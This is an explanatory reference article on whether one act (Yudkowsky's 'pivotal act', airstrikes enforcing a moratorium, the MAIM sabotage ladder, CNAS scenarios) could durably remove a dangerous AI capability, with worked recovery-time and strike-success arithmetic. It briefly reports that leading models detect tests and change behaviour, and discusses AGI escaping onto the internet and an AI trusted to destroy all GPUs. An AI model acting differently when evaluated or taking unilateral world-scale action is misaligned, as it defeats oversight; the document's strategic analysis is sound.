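# Can a single decisive intervention durably remove a dangerous AI capability?

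## What does it mean to remove an AI capability for good?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a program. It is dangerous if it could cause mass harm or overturn the balance of power between states. Common examples are advanced cyberattack and the automation of AI research itself. Some strategists and AI safety researchers have proposed ending such a capability in one act, before its developer or the developer's government can respond. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which includes sabotaging rival projects. Another proposal is the "pivotal act", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's prospects. Whether any such act could work depends on what it must remove and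 for how long.

### How a capability comes about

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data are the examples a system learns from, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms are the procedures that determine how the system is built and how it learns. Compute is processing power, which comes from thousands of specialized chips in data centers. They also count human skill as an input, because people have to put the other three together.

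The system that learns is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, the network predicts part of an example, such as the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The skill of finding software flaws emerges from these adjustments without anyone programming it by hand, and it can become strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

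According to the same review, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, which instills broad knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers.

Training produces a file containing the finished weights. To run the model, its owner loads that file onto chips and computes answers from it, which is called inference. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but inference for millions of users adds up to most of the world's AI compute, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more compute per question. Developers also wrap models in software that lets them use tools and pursue a goal over a long series of actions. A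 system's capabilities therefore depend mostly on its weights, but also on how many chips its owner can spare and on the software around it.

### What holds a capability afterward

The weights are the most compact thing a capability depends on. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Nevo and colleagues describe them as the result of all the costly inputs together, and warn that whoever acquires them could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that adversaries who steal weights could erase years of a developer's technological advantage. Weights that took months to produce can be copied about as quickly as any other file of the same size.

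Model weights can't run without chips and the data centers that house, power and cool them. The factories that make the chips determine how fast an owner can replace lost ones. Hardware is the easiest part for an outsider to get at, because it is physical and bulky and a small number of companies dominate several steps of its manufacture. Sastry and colleagues contrast it with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share while keeping their own copies.

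A capability also depends on methods, which include source code, training recipes, published papers, and the unpublished tricks that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call algorithmic secrets. These secrets can let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources. Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers probably neglect the security of these secrets more than that of the weights. People also carry methods in their heads. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but had a better idea.

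Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the consequence for sabotage in *Against racing to AGI* (2025): AI advances partly through better algorithms and better hardware, and neither depends on large clusters of chips in particular places. An attacker who destroys a data center can check from a satellite picture that it is gone. No comparable check exists for the last copy of a file, or for what two hundred engineers remember. (Developers can also try to take a skill out of the weights themselves, which researchers call unlearning, but only in the copies they control.)

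### Single, decisive, durable

An intervention is single if the intervener has nothing more to do once it is finished, even if it involves many coordinated steps. Disabling forty sites in one night would count as a single intervention, but returning every few months to disable whatever the other side has built since would not, even if each operation were brief.

A decisive intervention must finish before the target can save what matters, for instance by moving copies of the AI or dispersing chips. It must also remove enough that the target cannot reverse it just by deciding to. A shutdown that lasts only while the owner chooses to respect it is therefore not decisive.

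Durability is harder to define because it depends on the intervener's goal. The capability must stay gone for as long as that goal requires.

People also use "remove" for results of very different scope. A power failure at the only data center running a model disables the model until the power returns and the owner restarts it. If a fire destroys the data center and every copy of the weights the owner could reach, the owner loses the capability at least until it can retrain the model, but a thief who took a copy last year still has the capability. Removing it from the world would require that nobody, including the thief, still has it or can quickly get it.

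### Three ways back

The frame that follows is this reference's own simplification and comes from no published model. A removal lasts until the earliest of three events:

T = min(T_copy, T_rebuild, T_elsewhere)

T is the time from the intervention until anyone has the capability again. T_copy is the time until someone gets a surviving copy of the weights running. T_rebuild is the time the original actor needs to recreate the capability, with new hardware and a new training run if necessary. T_elsewhere is the time until another actor develops it independently. If the aim is only to deprive one actor of the capability, T_elsewhere doesn't matter, and that actor's recovery time is the shorter of T_rebuild and T_copy, counting only the copies it can reach.

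Suppose a developer has one large data center, a backup of its model weights in another city, and one serious competitor. The numbers below are made up and are in months.

| What the intervention does | T_copy | T_rebuild | T_elsewhere | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the data center | 1 | 30 | 14 | 1 |
| Also erases the backup | never | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Also destroys twice as much hardware | never | 60 | 14 | 14 |
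| Also sets back the competitor | never | 60 | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, the attacker wrecks a facility that takes two and a half years to replace but gains only one month, because the developer rents chips elsewhere and loads the backup. Erasing the backup raises the delay to 14 months. Destroying twice as much hardware, very likely the most violent of the four steps, adds nothing, because the competitor still reaches the capability on the same day. Only acting against the competitor too extends the delay further, and the attacker must then target two organizations, perhaps in two countries.

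A planner would not know how long each route would stay closed, and the chance that all of them stay closed can be much lower than the chance for any one. Suppose each of the three routes has an 80% chance of staying closed for two years. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three stay closed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But they may be linked. For example, staff who leave a ruined laboratory may join a competitor, which would slow rebuilding but speed up re-creation elsewhere. Without any assumption about how the routes are linked, the chance that all three stay closed could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

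Many proposals have the attacker act earlier, while the capability is still in development. The formula still works, but T then overstates the gain, because part of that time would have passed anyway. If sabotage leaves a project 36 months from its goal instead of 12, the attacker has gained 24 months. If the attacker stops only the leading project and the runner-up continues at its old pace, the capability is delayed worldwide by no more than the time the runner-up was behind.

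That gap may be small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download, only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Once a capability is in such a model, T_copy is close to zero for anyone with enough chips to run it. Developers also cannot recall these models after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That lag is in general performance, though, and a particular dangerous skill might take longer to spread.

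Followers may also slow down when the leader stops, since some of their progress comes from the leader's ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. When the model is fitted to those figures, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. The 12 months are an assumption of the scenario, not a measurement, but they show why a six-month gap can take twice that long to close.

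### How long is long enough?

An intervention is usually called delay if it postpones a capability, and denial if it prevents the capability for as long as the attacker needs. The same intervention can therefore be either, depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose it sets a capability back two years. That might be long enough for a government that wants to negotiate limits with a rival and already has a draft agreement, in which case it counts as denial. Someone who believes nobody should ever build the system would gain almost nothing from those two years and would consider them only a delay.

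The delays proposed in published plans vary widely in length. Barnett and Scher distinguish a short pause of months to years, meant to allow time for longer-term arrangements, from a moratorium that should last "years, decades, or centuries" if the safety problems take that long. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the standoff they describe to improve transparency and verification, and do not intend it to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see some value in a temporary slowdown, because people could develop social and technical protections in the meantime. All of these benefits depend on people using the time, so a three-year delay is less useful to a would-be negotiator if the attack that caused it also makes negotiation impossible for those three years.

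Each month of a pause is also worth less than the one before. Gan considers two countries that have both stopped advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. With compute doubling every six months, a secret program that starts later has more compute, so it crosses the same gap faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the pause at the start, and 5.74 months if it waited two years. This is a form of breakout time, the arms-control term for how long an actor needs to reach a forbidden capability once it tries in earnest. The other side has to detect the attempt and respond within that window. Under Gan's assumed costs and payoffs, an agreement no longer justifies the cost of monitoring it when the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months of pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point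 to month 31.8.

These figures describe an illustrative scenario about agreements rather than attacks, but the same mechanism applies to both. If an intervention leaves the chip factories running, the window for any later agreement is already shrinking when the agreement begins. Destroying the factories would slow the shrinking, but it would mean attacking a much larger target.

Permanent prevention would require all three times in the formula to be infinite. T_elsewhere is the hardest to make infinite because it depends on chips not yet made and methods not yet found. Barnett and Scher expect that if algorithms keep improving at the present rate, more and more of the existing hardware will be enough for dangerous AI work. They add that this trend might weaken because good ideas may get harder to find and people working illegally may lack the resources to look for them. A single intervention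 can destroy only what exists at the time. It can affect later attempts only indirectly, through the loss of knowledge and skilled people, fear of another intervention, or rules that others adopt afterward.

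## What one-time interventions have been proposed?

Anyone who proposes to remove an AI capability in one act has to explain what would happen afterward, when chip factories, engineers or a surviving copy of the weights could start to bring it back. The best-known proposals differ widely on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made two of them, one about an AI laboratory and one about governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff between states, and Jacob Stokes, an analyst in Washington, wants the United States to work out when and how it would intervene against China.

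### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field, would probably kill everyone. He reserves the term "pivotal act" for actions that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later. He chose such a strict definition to keep people from applying the term to anything merely useful.

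Yudkowsky argues that such an act is necessary in the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He imagines that a careful laboratory is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work, and manages to make it safe. Other laboratories are months or a few years behind, and some are less careful. Even if the first laboratory behaves well, one of the others eventually makes the fatal mistake. The first laboratory therefore has to use its AI, while it still leads, to do something large enough to stop the rest. Yudkowsky doesn't think a modest action would be enough. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other project, and if people could stop those projects by ordinary means, they wouldn't have to wait for the AI.

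Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most AI. The AI would build microscopic machines that spread through the world to find and destroy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate this and wouldn't want anyone to do it with a powerful AI, because the machines would have to operate in a very complicated environment. That would make the AI needlessly hard to align (that is, to give goals its makers can trust). He chose the example partly because he thought every real candidate was politically unacceptable to mention, and he wanted one he could honestly say he didn't support.

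Yudkowsky calls the example a mild overestimate of the power that a laboratory would need to prevent someone else from destroying the world soon afterward. If he is about right, the laboratory needs an AI that is nearly powerful enough to find every GPU on Earth, and must be able to trust it with that much freedom. He argues that many ideas for making AI safe don't meet this requirement because they apply only to systems that could never act on that scale.

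Another proposed pivotal act, which destroys nothing, is to copy the minds of trustworthy people into computers and run them fast enough to think for a thousand subjective years, in the hope that they find a solution. The standard objection is that anyone who can do this must already have AI beyond the human level, so the dangerous period would begin before the remedy was available.

### After the chips burn

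Chipmakers can replace melted GPUs. When people debated Yudkowsky's idea online in 2022, one critic asked what the successful laboratory would do after melting them. The critic argued that every government would treat the laboratory as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself by force. Governments would then rebuild the factories and carry on, in a more hostile world than before. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to be able to defeat every army, and then either govern or persuade those who do.

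This objection challenges the main attraction of the pivotal act, the hope that a limited AI built for one task would be easier to make safe than an AI trusted with the whole future. An AI that can hold off the world's armies and manage the aftermath isn't limited. The critic doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than a fully trustworthy one, or that the plan would be easier than persuading governments.

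A defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs wouldn't be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making more of them. That fits Yudkowsky's definition, since a delay of a few years is unlikely to matter in a billion years. But the answer leaves most of the problem unsolved. The weights of existing models would survive on ordinary storage drives, so the first new chips could run them, and engineers would still know how they had trained them.

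The same defender suggested two ways to close the gap, without claiming that either was realistic. An AI could release machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and do little else. The critic thought people would get around the machines' definition of a GPU, for instance by building processors of a different design. Alternatively, the AI could use propaganda so effective that governments never turned against the laboratory. The critic considered this another way of establishing world government, and pretty difficult to do safely.

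Another participant objected to the timetable. Intelligence may suggest new solutions, but someone still has to build the supply chains, factories and machines to carry them out, and a government could seize the laboratory during those months or years. Software might be quicker. In a more modest scenario, an AI spends a month finding flaws in widely used programs and writes a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This is easier to imagine because it requires much less, but it would also achieve less, since the victims could restore their machines and repair the flaws, and would be watching for a second attempt.

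### Critch's case against acting alone

In a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that a laboratory does harm by planning such an act, even if it never carries the act out. He means invasive acts, in which a single team forcibly shuts down all the others through methods such as sabotage, media campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means, and threats backed by a demonstration of power.

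Critch says that a laboratory preparing for a pivotal act has to hire people and build systems for the purpose, which other laboratories and governments will notice or suspect. Frightened competitors then have a reason to hurry and little reason to share safety research with an organization that intends to close them down. If the planners believe that the first team to reach AGI must act before the second one gets there, they may also act before they are sure that their own AI is safe. People who judge a pivotal act only by its results overlook these harms, which arise even if the act never takes place.

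Critch doesn't oppose the ability to destroy AI hardware. He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut it down quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly, but he objects to leaving this to the teams that build AGI. He would rather they showed their surprising new capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

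Yudkowsky answered that an emergency capability of this kind sounded obviously impossible in real life, but that he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch's side could get it built. He proposed an easier test first, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more transmissible or more harmful to study them. Another defender of unilateral acts pointed out that the world still hasn't banned this research, even though its danger is easy to understand, people have demonstrated it, ideas for regulating it exist, and no giant industry depends on it. AI is worse on each of these counts, so it's unclear why a demonstration to outsiders would lead governments to act together.

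One weakness of the comparison is that a dangerous virus threatens individuals more obviously than it threatens the state, whereas an AI that could convincingly overthrow a government would alarm the people who can order a shutdown. Another participant countered that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do far more. Neither point settles how governments would respond to an AI demonstration.

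The same defender also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one plan without comparing it with the other. The defender thought the plans should be judged by which one reduces the chance of human extinction more. They claimed that aiming to act alone makes it "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely that anyone carries out a pivotal act, even after counting the hostile reactions Critch describes. They offered no calculation. The claim assumes that agreement among the major governments is almost hopeless, so a reader who gives such an agreement even a modest chance can't accept the figure.

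Part of the disagreement is moral. One critic compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people favor a ban on virus research. A reply argued that a fairer comparison would be releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses, without waiting for official approval, because approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. The second comparison assumes that the virus works as intended. A laboratory with a new and barely tested AI could not justifiably assume that about its own plan, which is the same concern Critch raised about haste.

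An intermediate position was that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a conscientious team that finds itself with an AI able to stop every other project should probably use it. Being in that position would mean that others are close behind and that regulation has failed to prevent the situation. If conscientious teams also trusted each other to act, they would have no need to race among themselves. Such trust would be hard to establish, because competing laboratories would have to agree on who is conscientious, and a team that expected to be left out would race anyway.

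### Airstrikes to enforce a moratorium

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that he hadn't signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone may use to train a system.

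Yudkowsky's sentence about countries outside the moratorium attracted the most attention. If intelligence shows such a country building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. He also said that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

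In the article, the strike comes after an agreement and is meant to keep one defector from undoing it, although people often quote the line as though he had proposed bombing the AI industry. The target is also very different from the pivotal act's. An ordinary air force can destroy a large building, so the plan needs no superhuman AI, but someone has to find the building. Because each strike removes just one cluster, the number of strikes depends on how many countries defy the moratorium and how often.

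The measures around the strike are supposed to make its effect last. Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on compute to be lowered over the years to make up for training methods that need less and less of it, so he was already assuming that a fixed limit would stop working. The plan closely resembles the emergency capability he had called impossible a year earlier, since in both cases a group of states, acting openly, stands ready to destroy hardware. He presented the plan as what survival would require, not as a forecast of what governments would do.

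### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance has a motive to sabotage the rival's project, even without any prior agreement between them. The rival might succeed and gain the power to subdue everyone else, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, including itself. If every major state knows this, none can bid for dominance and expect the others to leave it alone. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

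Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. He separates MAIM as a description of how states will behave from MAIM as a recommendation, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second. On the descriptive reading, Hendrycks and colleagues only forecast that rivals will attack each other's AI projects. On the other reading, they advise states to keep such attacks possible, to state in advance what would provoke them, and to build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

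The means of attack form an escalation ladder, on which a state can move to more severe actions when milder ones fail. The first step is espionage, which doesn't remove any capability but which a state needs in order to know which project to disrupt and when. The next is covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to Stuxnet. Insiders or hackers interfere with training so that the finished model performs poorly, ideally without its owner knowing why. When secrecy becomes too limiting, the state can turn to open cyberattacks on the systems that support a data center, which the owner will certainly notice.

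Kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction with weapons, comes next. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be unnecessary but think some leaders may consider it if everything else falls short. The last resort is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. These would pressure the rival government to give up the capability without removing it directly, so the result would last only as long as that government would rather give in than face what comes next.

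An escalation ladder makes little sense as a plan for a single decisive attack. Each step exists because the one before it may fail, and a state that has degraded one training run has to be ready for the next. The rival's expectation of further attacks is supposed to make the effect last, so if the plan works, much of its effect comes from attacks that never take place. Whether states would be deterred is disputed, and if they aren't, the attacker has to escalate or repeat its attacks.

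### What CNAS recommends

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the choices facing the United States and China in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do.

Of Stokes's nine recommendations to American policymakers, the closest to a one-time intervention is a scenario exercise to test when and how the government might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which any such intervention would depend on. A third recommendation is that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which would spread the capability to a second country rather than remove it.

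Press coverage of the report was much more dramatic. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, presents the report as a call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers. It includes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to the article, Stokes also writes that a country that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* lists the physical option last and says it would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

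The report's executive summary, introduction and list of recommendations contain none of this wording and don't mention bombing. One reader searched the report for the line about conventional munitions and for another that calls bombing a major threshold in US-China relations, and said they couldn't find either. The sentences could still come from the detailed chapters or from something Stokes said aloud. At an online event, he did say that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. If the quotations are accurate, he lists bombing as an option but also warns against it, which doesn't amount to proposing it.

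Both articles also say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS expressly declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge and asks what would follow if it did. The summary contains an argument against hasty intervention. A state that builds AGI doesn't automatically dominate, because it still has to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, which may sometimes be unworkable. By contrast, Yudkowsky expects the first unsafe superintelligence to end humanity, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that sole control of one could threaten other states' survival. If Stokes is right that the advantage takes time to build up, a government that is behind has less reason to strike on the first alarming report. It may not get a clear report anyway, since he warns that AGI's arrival might be neither distinct nor observable.

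While China is on the cusp of AGI, an attacker would have to interrupt a project, but after China has AGI, the attacker would have to remove a finished system and any copies of it. The passages in the press about sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" seem to concern the harder task of removing a finished system.

### Single acts and standing arrangements

Few of the proposals even aim to leave the intervener with nothing more to do.

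| Proposal | Who acts | Target | What should make the effect last | How many acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Burn all GPUs" (Yudkowsky's illustration) | The first laboratory with AGI | Every GPU in the world | Nothing in the example itself; a defender suggests machines that keep destroying chips, or mass persuasion | One, if an AI system carries on the work |
| Emergency shutdown of hardware (Critch) | Humanity at large, not an AGI laboratory | Hardware in an escaped or reckless project | Regulation that outsiders help to bring in | One per emergency |
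| Airstrike on a rogue data center (Yudkowsky in *TIME*) | States that have joined a moratorium | A cluster outside the agreement | The moratorium, chip tracking and a falling ceiling on compute | One per violation |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Any state that feels threatened | A rival's bid for AI dominance | The expectation of further attacks | As many as it takes |
| Scenario exercise (CNAS) | The United States | China's development of AGI | Left open | Left open |

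Only the pivotal act is meant to be a single intervention, and even "burn all GPUs" is less clearly single when it is designed to be permanent. If indestructible machines patrol the world for GPUs, the laboratory finishes its work on the first day, but the enforcement continues indefinitely, and nobody may be able to stop it. In that case, a mistake in what the machines count as a GPU would also be permanent. Under the moratorium, inspectors and air forces would do the enforcement instead. They could correct their mistakes, but the governments that pay them could also change their minds.

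## Could one strike come in time and reach everything that matters?

Anyone planning a single strike has to choose a date and targets, and both choices are harder for AI than for most weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

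### When would the attacker strike?

A red line is a threshold that triggers a response when someone crosses it. The best-known candidate for AI is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Each generation of AI systems would design a better one, and the country that owned them might reach superintelligence before its rivals could catch up. In Hendrycks's example, thousands of AIs do all the research. He expects the process to take months and thinks outsiders could notice and disrupt it.

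David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. An AI that writes software by itself is an acceptable product, but its owner might also use it to make a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He thinks the step from one use to the other is so short that a foreign government probably couldn't watch closely enough or respond quickly enough.

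Progress toward the line is also gradual. If AI does 40% of a laboratory's research in one quarter and 45% in the next (made-up figures), the increase is hardly a reason for war, and neither is the one after it. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", or taking what one wants in steps too small to justify a response. The process may have begun, since Rendall and colleagues see the crucial role that AI coding agents already play in building AI as a possible early stage of it.

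A red line around AI research would also cover a lot of ordinary software work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research, so a developer might cross the line while trying to build a better programming assistant. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, would be easier to check, but another interviewee warned that the more concrete the line is, the less it has to do with the danger.

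Post-training and better tools can also make a model dangerous after its main training run, and Abecassis notes that developers can't entirely foresee how much these will improve it. A government that watches for enormous training runs might see one produce a harmless model, then miss the improvement that makes it dangerous six months later, which may not need a new data center.

Developers may also hide their progress. Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems that are best at coding or AI research for their own use. The most common reasons were that a public release would help competitors and that serving customers takes chips away from research. If a company sells a weaker version and keeps the full one, a rival government that tries the public product will underestimate what the company has. The developer's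 own tests may also be misleading, because leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior, as Rendall and colleagues note. Some interviewees doubted that such secrets would last, since staff change jobs and companies like to boast. The sample wasn't random, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers expect secrecy than of how many do.

### What can outsiders see?

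A foreign government can see large buildings and track many chip purchases, but Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can learn enough from them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers article, he imagines American officials who see China stockpile advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and sabotage what was only a national cloud-computing project. Officials could also miss a powerful new model design that doesn't show up in chip purchases.

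Arnold's example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers attributed its low cost partly to better algorithms, and senior officials from two American administrations said they hadn't expected it. R1 shows that outsiders can misjudge how efficient a competitor is. It is weaker evidence that a project far ahead of everyone else could stay hidden, because OpenAI had already released a similar model.

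The number of places to watch makes the problem worse. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some of them spread over several sites. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information to look further behind than it is. More spying would help, but a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it, and the target may treat the spying as an attempt to win the race.

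Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. Even if waiting until then proved too late, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis had already called the reliance on inspections circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a convincing threat over a red line if it needs inspections to tell when that line has been crossed.

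The estimate of months is a forecast, since nobody has observed a full recursion. Even if it is right, a strike may come too late. If a recursion takes six months, and the attacker needs three months to notice it, one to confirm it and two to decide and prepare, the recursion will be finished by the day of the strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable defense of deterrence, but a government that wants to strike only once must still choose a day, and a vague threshold doesn't help it do that.

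### Early or late

The earlier a strike comes, the less it has to destroy. Before training ends, there is no finished model to steal or back up, and while a data center is under construction, the chips may not have arrived. But there is also less evidence to justify an early strike, because most projects that might become dangerous aren't dangerous yet, and many never will be.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 early projects would eventually produce the dangerous capability. An intelligence service correctly flags 90% of those (45 projects) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 (95 projects). Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or 32%, are dangerous. If the service waits until half of the remaining candidates are dangerous, the same methods produce a list in which 90% of the flagged projects are dangerous. By then, though, some of the dangerous projects may have finished their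 models and copied them.

According to Arnold, a frightened government must choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking in the belief that retaliation would be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposals. Even if they are right, a government would still have to choose between waiting and attacking.

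Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities, and a factory or data center takes a long time to build. But the line would also cover projects that would never have produced anything dangerous, and he accepts that it would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. An attacker could be confident that the target was a large AI data center, but would still have to justify attacking one that had done no harm.

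### The arithmetic of a complete strike

Now suppose the attacker gets the date right and has to destroy *n* targets, and each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*. The chances multiply, as they did for the three routes back to a capability, so the chance of destroying every target is *p*ⁿ.

| Number of targets | All destroyed if *p* = 95% | All destroyed if *p* = 99% | *p* needed for a 90% chance of destroying all |
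|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 99.65% |
| 300 | less than one in a million | 5% | 99.965% |

If each of 30 attacks has a 95% chance of success, the operation as a whole will leave one or more targets standing about four times in five. Raising the chance at each site to 99% still leaves a 26% chance of missing at least one. For a 90% chance of complete success, each attack could fail no more than about once in 285 attempts.

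The calculation also assumes that the list of sites is complete. If there is a 20% chance that the rival has another site the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of complete success falls from 74% to about 59%. Even if better weapons made every attack on a known site certain to succeed, that chance would be no higher than 80%.

Real target lists may be long. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, pointing out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. The disagreement is partly about which targets belong on the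 list. Interrupting one training run may require hitting only a single campus, but removing the capability from a country also requires reaching every other place where the country could run the model.

### When failures are linked

Attacks rarely succeed or fail independently. Suppose all 30 attacks rely on the same software flaw, and there is a 95% chance that the rival hasn't repaired it. If they all work when the flaw is there and all fail when it isn't, the chance that all 30 succeed is 95%, compared with 21% if each had an independent 95% chance. But there is also a 5% chance that the attacker destroys nothing and may reveal the attempt.

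If each of *n* attacks has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is between 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, and *p*. For 30 attacks at 99% each, the range is 70% to 99%. At 95% each, it is zero to 95%, so a planner who knows how reliable each attack is but not how the failures are linked knows very little about whether the whole operation will succeed.

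The first explosion or failed server puts everyone else on guard and makes later attacks less likely to succeed, so a complete strike has to reach all its targets at nearly the same moment. Abecassis thinks that software designed to wreck computer hardware would have particular trouble doing this, because a country's AI chips are of different types and belong to different organizations. The owners might notice the attack at one site and switch off the power at the others. He adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

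Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises, simulated crises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed development, but he hadn't yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop it. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games depend on what the organizers assume about sabotage.

### Destroying most of the chips

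Missing a few targets matters less when the strike is aimed at compute. If 30 data centers are equally large and each has a 95% chance of destruction, the attacker can expect to destroy 95% of the country's AI chips, even though the chance of destroying all 30 is only 21%. A developer left with a twentieth of its compute can't run as many copies of a model or train a new one nearly as fast, at least until it replaces the chips.

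A strike may reduce the dangerous capability by less than the damage suggests, though, because the owner decides how to use whatever is left. Suppose a dangerous project uses 15% of a country's AI compute, and the rest serves customers and does other research. A strike that destroys 80% of the chips leaves 20%. If the surviving chips are suitable and close enough together, the government can take them from other uses and continue the dangerous project at full speed.

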